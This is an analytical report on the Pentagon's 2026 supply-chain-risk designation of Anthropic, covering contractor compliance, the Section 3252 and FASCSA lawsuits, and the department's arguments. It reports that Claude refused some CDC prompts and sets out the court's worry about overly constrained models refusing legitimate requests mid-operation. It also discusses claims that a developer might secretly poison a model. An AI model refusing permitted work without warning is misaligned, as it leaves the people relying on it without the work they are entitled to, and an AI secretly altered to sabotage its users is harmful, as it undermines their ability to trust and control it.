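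Contractors had to guess how far the department would go. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, wrote on 2 March in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that Hegseth's order seemed to exceed the law but that the department could enforce it informally. They could not rule out the department threatening to designate other companies for dealing with Anthropic. JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* advised calm because there was no compliance deadline yet and nothing to certify. Both pieces of advice were reasonable, but a company that gets most of its income from the department may obey an order its lawyers consider invalid.

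By 1 May the department was not applying the post as written. That day it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April. A court had blocked the post by then but had not required the department to offer these companies new work.

### Finding, replacing and certifying

Davies wanted the restriction written into all current and future defense contracts, but her order took months to reach some companies. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May, and Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180-day period allowed by Davies's second memo. The contractors had until 1 August to report any use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove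 them. Some had heard about the requirement earlier, but a company that first learned of it from this notice had 54 days to remove the products.

Contractors can have difficulty finding where they use Claude, because a tool they rent may send their text to it without their knowledge. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), another law firm's guide, told contractors to check online services, programming tools and AI assistants as well as direct connections to Claude, and to review how they prepared proposals and handled government data. Under the FASCSA clause, a contractor that finds a prohibited use must report it within three business days and, within ten, submit a plan for dealing with it.

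Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), written for contractors in July, describes certification forms and deadlines that differed between agencies, and even between offices within one agency. The wording of one form was ambiguous enough that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Prime contractors, which hold the main contract and hire subcontractors, sometimes wrote their own versions, so a small supplier could receive several conflicting forms in a week.

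Some of the questionnaires asked whether a company planned to adopt Anthropic's products. Many ended with a reference to the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the government. Mayer Brown adds that some requests went beyond what the contracts required, and that some of those contracts had no supply-chain clause.

Contractors could not safely wait for the courts. The Milwaukee Sun reported that after Judge Lin's August ruling, Emil Michael said the label still applied to the defense industry as well as the department. The appeals court then upheld the FASCSA designation four days before the deadline for removal.

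### One company's choices

Consider a hypothetical software company with 40 employees. Its main product sorts incoming reports for an Air Force command center, and it sells a similar product to ambulance services. Both products use Claude to write summaries. The programmers use Claude Code, and the office staff use Claude to draft job advertisements.

| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
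|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the Air Force product | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Claude Code, to write the Air Force product | Forbidden | Allowed | Possibly forbidden |
| Summaries in the ambulance product | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Job advertisements | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The company confirms on a Monday that its Air Force product contains Claude, so it must tell the contracting officer by Thursday. While preparing its plan, it discovers that a rented code-checking tool also runs on Claude. It asks its other vendors whether their products use Claude and waits for answers.

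Replacing Claude in the Air Force product takes 600 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $90,000. The company may legally keep Claude in the ambulance product, but then it must maintain and test two versions of the same feature. If that costs another $60,000 a year and the replacement is nearly as good, the company will probably drop Claude from both products. Its programmers also switch away from Claude Code, because nobody can tell them for certain that they're allowed to use it.

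The prime contractor then sends the company a form. The company must either certify that a full audit of its internal systems found no Anthropic products or commit to removing them all by a fixed date. It can't truthfully certify that while its office staff still use Claude. It could send back a narrower statement covering only the Air Force contract, as Mayer Brown recommends, but the prime contractor might prefer a supplier that simply signs, and canceling the office subscription is easier.

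The company has stopped using Claude altogether, which is close to what Hegseth's post demanded and much more than the law required. Real companies have received advice that could lead to the same result. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

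The company might get some of its $90,000 back. Contractors can ask for an "equitable adjustment", a change in price or schedule when the government alters the work. Mayer Brown told its readers to record any extra labor and delay to support such a request. If the Air Force refuses to pay, the company bears the cost of the switch instead of the department, and may charge more for the next contract.

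### What companies did

Large contractors reported little trouble. Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" and would look to other providers of language models. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, O'Brien and Toropin reported. Microsoft has enough staff and separate products to keep those projects apart from its defense work, which would be harder for the invented company.

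Ten defense start-ups backed by J2 Ventures, an investment firm, dropped Claude for their military work. They had probably chosen it because they liked it, so switching may have lowered the quality of their work or taken time, but nobody has published how much. One investor's companies also don't reliably represent the whole industry. Palantir's work on Maven is still the clearest case of expensive rebuilding.

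Trade associations described much wider disruption. The district court quoted their report of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They said some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defense contracts. Their account fits the confusion that Mayer Brown found, but they were supporting one side of a lawsuit, and the quoted passage doesn't include dollar figures or the number of companies affected.

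As of early December 2026, the public evidence consists mostly of deadlines and descriptions. No one has published a count of how many contractors had to remove Claude, how many defense projects ran late as a result, or how many contractors asked the department for money. The department expected to change some contracts. The Air Force Research Laboratory set its early deadline partly to "facilitate any necessary modifications to your contract", according to the memo that Breaking Defense obtained. Even companies that had never used Claude had to investigate and fill in the forms, and officials had to process the forms.

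### Anthropic's losses and the department's

The largest sums in the dispute are Anthropic's own projected losses. The company told the district court that the restrictions could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the department by 50 to 100 percent. It feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Anthropic made this forecast while seeking the court's protection, and it assumed that the government would enforce every restriction, including the ban on doing business with contractors. The actual loss was probably smaller, since the court blocked much of the ban within a month.

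Anthropic also kept growing. Its annualized revenue, the yearly total implied by its current sales, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, according to *Who Controls Military AI*. In the week after the orders, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, which O'Brien and Toropin attribute to support for the company's stance. The ban may still have reduced Anthropic's revenue, particularly from government work.

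Little of this shows harm to the department. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic lost business, but the switch did not affect the military. Other civilian losses did not last. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

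When a defense contractor moves its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, the department loses only if the contractor's work becomes slower, worse or more expensive. That probably happened in some cases, because rebuilding working software takes programmers away from other work.

### Did other AI companies become warier?

Many people in the industry objected to the ban. Besides Microsoft's brief and the open letter from Google and OpenAI staff, Anthropic had support in court from employees of those two companies, including Google's Jeff Dean. In a brief, 38 people at major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who understand the technology best. TechNet (2026) and other technology trade associations warned the appeals court in April about the risks to federal procurement, and government contractors' associations told Judge Lin that their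 members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

A group including former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired leaders of the Air Force, Army and Navy also raised concerns in a letter to lawmakers on 5 March, the day the department announced the designation. They called it a "category error" to take a tool meant to counter foreign infiltration and use it to punish an American company for keeping its safeguards. Their experience makes the warning worth taking seriously, but they wrote before any supplier had time to react.

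None of these people were refusing to sell to the department. Employees can sometimes change a company's decision, as about 3,100 protesters at Google did over Project Maven in 2018, but the 2026 letter did not stop Google's new agreement. In February 2025, a year before the ban, Google had already removed from its website its pledge not to build AI for weapons and surveillance. Its attitude to defense work had been changing for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

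Hegseth was right that he could find other willing suppliers. Even Microsoft, which had backed Anthropic in court, was among the eight companies in the agreements of 1 May. Vincent reported that by September officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. Hegseth had also told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had many other vendors that had "never raised" the company's concerns. That was an exaggeration, since OpenAI asked for similar limits that same week.

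Google's agreement, signed about two months after OpenAI's, had weaker limits, although stricter limits would be expected if the ban had made companies more demanding. Google may have cared less about the limits or wanted the work more. Anthropic's example may also have discouraged it from bargaining harder, in which case the ban strengthened the department's position.

The agreements aren't conclusive evidence, because a company might sign out of fear as readily as out of enthusiasm. They also leave out companies that never applied. Mortlock and colleagues advised prospective contractors to consider the risks to their business and reputation before negotiating with the administration. If a start-up took this advice and sold only to civilian customers, there would be no public record of its decision. The department could lose useful products this way, particularly from small firms that can't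 afford a long lawsuit, but nobody has identified a company that stayed away because of the ban.

Companies also had a commercial reason to be cautious. The day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, US users uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, according to *Who Controls Military AI*. Users were angry partly because OpenAI took the work just as the government was punishing Anthropic, so the ban probably made the reaction worse. OpenAI continued working with the department despite the reaction.

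Suppliers have probably become more careful about what they say publicly. The appeals court's ruling could make contractors more cautious about publicizing disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Officials may welcome fewer public arguments during negotiations, but the military needs to hear when the people who build the models doubt their reliability. The dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether its model was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Companies can still raise such doubts privately, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

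## Is the ban lawful, and what did the lawsuits change?

As of early December 2026, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but it may not stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under Section 3252 and blocked the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted on 27 February. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, under FASCSA, and that designation is enough to sustain most of the ban. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

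### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce a "supply chain risk", which the law defines as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, plant an "unwanted function" in it or otherwise subvert it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

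FASCSA, passed in 2018, gives the head of any federal agency a similar power. Its definition of a supply-chain risk is broader. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of dangers also includes extracting data and "otherwise" manipulating a product.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of any federal agency |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
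| Whose actions create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |
| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

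Lin thought Section 3252 probably does not require advance notice because Congress expected the targets to be foreign actors with no constitutional right to a hearing. Congress included other safeguards, requiring the secretary to consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

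Under FASCSA, a company has 60 days from receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March, the same day as its California suit, which also challenged the February orders.

FASCSA also authorizes exclusion orders, which can bind several agencies at once. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, written in the spring, the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

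### The department's evidence

Lin found that the department's entire explanation for the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", became hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology during an active operation.

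Michael later explained the "approval role" in a sworn statement. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the department had good reason to refuse, since a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. But that is only a reason to reject a contract term. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

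Anthropic's questioning of an operation consisted of a remark that an unnamed executive made to a software supplier. The file did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and nobody disputed this.

The government's central technical claim held up worst in court. Anthropic gave a detailed account of how the military receives Claude, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. According to that account, the model does not change once it is running on the department's systems, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it off or see what users type. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone can use it.

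The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Their remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the department could no longer trust the company.

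### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin's first ruling, on 26 March, was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue when one side will probably win. She thought Anthropic would probably show that the government had punished it for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) describes a 43-page opinion that criticized the Pentagon. The order returned Anthropic to its position on 27 February, before the posts.

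On 2 April, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial because, in her view, the government had not raised a real dispute about any fact that mattered.

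**Free speech.** The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on a public issue. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that such actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Lin relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" in his post, and Michael had repeatedly cited the company's public statements in his memo as grounds for distrust.

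The government could still have won by proving it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin rejected this argument, citing a government filing that said Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the danger, accepting "all lawful purposes" would not have removed it, so the refusal alone could not explain the designation. She added that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

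Her argument about timing is less convincing. She stressed that the penalties came the day after Amodei published his refusal. But Hegseth had set that deadline three days earlier and threatened the designation if Anthropic said no, so a private refusal might have had the same result on the same day. Lin answered that Hegseth made the threat only after weeks of press coverage. The memo is stronger evidence because in it the department gave Anthropic's publicity as a reason.

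When asked at the hearing whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work, and the government had publicly labeled it a danger to the country. Lin thought a warning would have been useful as well as fair, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Secrecy did not justify the delay, because the government later put its whole file on the court's public docket.

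She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the department should first have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond, since the department had shown no particular urgency.

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and that an openly stated contract term is not one. A customer who knows what a supplier refuses to do can hire someone else, but can't respond that way to sabotage it doesn't know about. Lin saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and she thought that months of cordial negotiation made this unlikely.

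She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the intelligence under secretary. He said a reorganization had given his office that job, but the department had not changed the regulation.

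Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". An official who considered the company a likely saboteur would probably not have written this. A milder reading is that the department meant the designation as leverage, but Section 3252 does not allow that either.

Anthropic lost parts of the case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

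Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, criticized the ruling the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but a weaker reason to label the old supplier a security risk.

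### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation while it considered the FASCSA case. The three judges who heard the case were Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, and Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees.

The judges weighed the harm to each side without yet ruling on whether the designation was legal. They called the legal questions novel and difficult, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In passages that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes, they said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would have had judges managing how the department obtained vital AI during a war. They did speed up the case, scheduling oral argument for 19 May.

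Reddy, Talati and Andrews (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit*, that the order was in tension with Lin's injunction. Contractors now faced one designation that a court had blocked and a very similar one that another court had left in place.

At the May argument, Judge Katsas was willing to set aside the parts of the government's case that had failed. He told the lawyers to forget the "crazy rhetoric" and the idea of a real-time kill switch, because the department would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular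 overreach".

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well add new red lines. She said the department had used the designation because it needed to act quickly. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. That argument matters because both laws require that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The department's one possible answer, which it gave to Lin, was that canceling its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supplied. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in the memo and that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with subcontractors.

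The decision took another four months. Two days after the argument, the judges asked for more briefs. In early June Anthropic told them the department had responded to its request for reconsideration, and later that month the court combined the case with a second petition from the company, which probably challenged that response. Another round of briefs followed, which Henderson would have refused.

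On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. He wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors created a risk that FASCSA covers. In his view, balancing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job, and Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution. The majority also rejected the claim that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

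Reuters quotes the opinion's main practical concern, "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse a legitimate one at a critical moment, even if no one at Anthropic interfered. In 2025, Claude similarly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency.

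The example only slightly supports the majority's view. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The military had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, and could test it on its own scenarios before using it. Any other company's model might also refuse an order unexpectedly, so the majority's concern justifies testing every model carefully but is a weaker reason for labeling Anthropic alone a supply-chain risk.

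Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary is almost certainly mistaken when it says that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, since that would put her in agreement with the majority.

FASCSA's wording supports the majority more than Section 3252's would have, because Hegseth had to show only that "any person" might manipulate the product, not that Anthropic was an adversary. But "sabotage" and "manipulate" naturally describe interfering with a product, not publishing a limit on its use, so Henderson's reading seems closer to the text. The majority's reading is more understandable if judges should hesitate to overrule a defense secretary about a technology that nobody fully understands.

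### How both results can stand

The two courts ruled on legally distinct decisions. Lin reviewed the February orders and the Section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the action under FASCSA. An agency can break one law and comply with another, even when it takes nearly the same action under each for the same reasons.

| Period in 2026 | February orders | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
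|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 3 March | In force | None yet | None yet |
| 4 March to 1 April | In force | In force | In force |
| 2 April to 26 August | On hold | On hold | In force |
| 27 August to 24 September | Blocked permanently | Struck down | In force |
| Since 25 September | Blocked permanently | Struck down | In force, with the appeals court's approval |

From 4 March onward, the department always had at least one valid designation against Anthropic, so the September ruling changed little in practice. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defense work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the panel delayed its decision, but the delay did not affect contractors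 because the court had never suspended the designation.

The reasoning of the two courts is harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the majority found no retaliation in a designation that grew out of the same dispute. Lin also saw no emergency that justified acting without notice. By Morse's account, the majority accepted the department's immediate exclusion of Anthropic on urgent national security grounds. Neither court has authority over the other. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin, two appeals courts would be in conflict over the same events, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to step in.

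### Lutnick and Michael

The partial victories confused even members of the administration. In early September, a week after Lin's ruling, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made comments about Anthropic that seemed to contradict the ban. Michael replied on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, the Milwaukee Sun reported.

Michael was right about the law. Lin's ruling did not affect the FASCSA designation, and Lutnick has no power over the Pentagon's decisions on its suppliers. But when Michael added that the label still applied to the defense industry, a contractor could easily have taken him to mean that Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic had survived. Lin had just permanently blocked that ban, leaving only the restriction on defense work.

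### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The Pentagon declined to comment.

Full courts rarely rehear cases, and mostly do so when a ruling conflicts with earlier decisions or raises an exceptionally important question. Anthropic argues that this ruling does both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's claim that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the warning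 to other companies that they could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The argument about notice may be Anthropic's best. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon owed a warning to Hesai, a Chinese company on a military blacklist. The next day Anthropic sent the panel a letter about a new ruling, very probably that one. The full court may find it awkward to give Hesai more procedural protection than an American company. The department can reply that FASCSA expressly allows an agency to delay notice in an urgent case, so the outcome may depend on whether this one really was urgent. Swingle's claim that the department had to move fast is hard to reconcile with the six-month phase-out, during which Claude stayed in use in a war. But the designation also stopped new purchases at once, which could have been urgent even if removing the old software was not.

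Morse predicts that the full court will probably take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to reverse such panels.

The rehearing request was still pending in late November. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment while it decides, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the Ninth Circuit may also have to consider the dispute.

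Congress could settle the main legal question by stating whether an openly declared limit on a product's use can count as a supply-chain risk, but it had shown little interest by August. Lin noted that Congress had not asked the department for more information after receiving Hegseth's letters, although the letters lacked the explanation that Section 3252 requires.

### What the litigation did to the department

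The lawsuits barely slowed the removal of Claude, because Lin's injunction let the department change suppliers and the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout. When the government asked her in August to delay her final order by seven days, she refused, noting that it had followed the injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm. This is evidence that the litigation did not damage military operations, since the government had every reason to report any damage.

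The lawsuits burdened the department mainly with legal work and confusion. It defended two cases at once, and filed a main brief and two supplementary ones in the Washington case alone. Its staff and contractors had to follow rules whose legal basis changed in April, August and September. For seven months, any official planning to replace Claude had to consider that a court might make the work unnecessary.

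The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, the broadest of his measures, and did not defend that part of his post. If the department uses Section 3252 again, it will have to explain which milder measures it considered, and it would be wise to have the intelligence under secretary write the risk assessment. Lin's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but they may well find it persuasive, and the department's lawyers will want to avoid another like it.

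The litigation strengthened the department's position under FASCSA. Companies must bring challenges under that law in the D.C. Circuit, so the September opinion will govern future cases unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. The next time a supplier refuses its terms, the department can rely on FASCSA alone and cite a precedent in which it won with little documentation and a disputed theory of the risk. Other agencies can use the same law.

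A defeat before the full court would take away that precedent but would do much less to return Claude to military use. The department says it has already stopped using Anthropic's products, and neither court has questioned its right to buy AI from another supplier.

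## What is the Pentagon's case for the ban?

The department argues that elected leaders and the military, not a software company, should decide which lawful uses of AI are acceptable. It also argues that a supplier able to refuse, alter or withdraw an important tool during a war is a danger. Together, these arguments make a good case for no longer depending on Anthropic, but a weaker one for designating the company a supply-chain risk and for doing so on the eve of a war.

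### Who decides what the military may do

Trump wrote in a 27 February post that the decision on how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth wrote that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, compared Claude to a plane bought from Boeing or Lockheed, arguing that the department chooses where it goes. In a Ruthless podcast interview that CDR Salamander transcribed in August, he recalled saying, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to."

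This is an argument about democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut his budget, but they have no such power over Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to check each mission against several companies' policies as well as the law. CDR Salamander, who sympathizes with Michael, was reminded of his time at the NATO-led headquarters in Kabul, where he had to plan around some countries' rules forbidding their troops in Afghanistan to leave their bases.

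The best part of the department's case is that Anthropic's contract did not let it choose to override the limit on fully autonomous weapons and accept the risk. That limit was partly safety advice, like an aircraft manufacturer's guidance on how high and how fast a plane can safely fly. An air force, however, can ignore the manufacturer's guidance in an emergency.

But the principle doesn't oblige a company to sell on the government's terms. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Michael asked why Anthropic would want the department as a customer if the company didn't want its AI "to do Department of War things". That is a good reason for the two sides to part, and Amodei had already offered to help them do so.

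### Michael's account of the "whoa moment"

Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts that officials had signed under President Biden. He told Pirate Wires in March that Anthropic's contract had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He said one of them forbade using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. In the Ruthless interview, he said the terms also barred using it for battlefield management and defense against missile attacks. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum made this demand a general rule.

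Michael says the two sides then spent three months arguing over hypothetical attacks. In one, a swarm of drones attacks a base at night while the soldiers are asleep, and only a laser guided by AI can stop it. In March he said Anthropic had granted an exception for this case, but in the later interview he said the company had only thought it could "work on that".

In another scenario, a missile approaches at more than five times the speed of sound, leaving 90 seconds to respond (two minutes in the later telling). Michael says Anthropic's negotiators told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this "patently false", according to Semafor reporting cited by Pirate Wires. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it, though the article names none of them. He has also made the claim in a sworn statement, which deserves more weight than a podcast anecdote.

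After the January raid on Venezuela, by Michael's account, a senior Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude, and a worried Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Michael took the question as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw the software, or add a restriction to it, if it disapproved of an operation. He remembered wondering "what if this software went down" in the next such raid and left troops at risk. Ma reported that Michael went to Hegseth, and that it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" to see how dependent they were on one company with no alternative.

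The evidence that Anthropic was threatening anyone is weak. Michael heard about the conversation secondhand, and Anthropic denies his version. But the leaders had reason to be alarmed even if the question was innocent, because they had noticed that losing one supplier could disrupt an operation.

Michael's later account is less reliable on how the talks ended. He said Hegseth gave Anthropic a week, but the deadline was three days. He also said that on the Thursday before the deadline the company pulled out while calling Trump a dictator and comparing Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman to Stalin and Hitler. In his public statement that day, Amodei said only that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He attacked the administration and OpenAI in a memo to his staff, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to Friday, and the press published it the following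 week. Michael may have merged the two documents. The memo probably wasn't a reason for the ban, because nothing in the court file suggests that officials had seen it when Hegseth signed the designation.

### From dependence to exclusion

Put in order, the officials' argument runs as follows:

1. The military depended on one company's model for classified work.
2. That company set its own limits on lawful uses.
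3. It might therefore interrupt the military's work by withdrawing the model, changing it or training it to refuse.
4. An interruption in combat could cost lives, so the department should remove the model on its own schedule, even at a price.

**Dependence.** Nobody disputes that the department relied heavily on Claude. The natural remedy is to add suppliers, and Michael said in March that he wanted all the AI companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". Once OpenAI, xAI and Google were available, removing Anthropic left the department with fewer alternatives.

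The 25 pages are out of date on which of Anthropic's limits the two sides were still fighting over by February. According to the court, Anthropic agreed during the talks to drop most of its restrictions, leaving only the two red lines. The policy in force in January already allowed the military to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations.

Michael's missile example may still have fallen under one of them, since an interceptor that chooses its target and fires without a person is a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition. Michael wants such systems for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space. But he also said Anthropic was open to the argument for automating missile defense, so his best example is one on which he thought the company would give way.

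Michael had better grounds for worrying about the future. The department is working to make swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomous, partly because China could do the same. A limit that affected little of its work in 2026 might affect much more in a few years. SecurityWeek quotes Michael as saying he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for autonomous systems, and "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle".

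**The risk of interruption.** Officials described several dangers, some much more likely than others. The government eventually conceded in court that Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely. Claude might refuse a legitimate request, but so might any other company's model. Michael also warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to make things up or ignore instructions, which could also happen at any AI company. The department audited its existing Anthropic software for tampering, and its lawyers never told the court that the audit had found any.

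The most realistic danger is that Anthropic would stop supplying new versions of Claude. At the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the concern was the current model or the one the military would need in three months, because by then AI would be "totally different", Axios reported. An installed copy of Claude would keep working but soon fall behind. Anthropic could cause this lawfully, without sabotage, by declining to renew a contract. Amodei's promise to keep the models available applied only to the handover.

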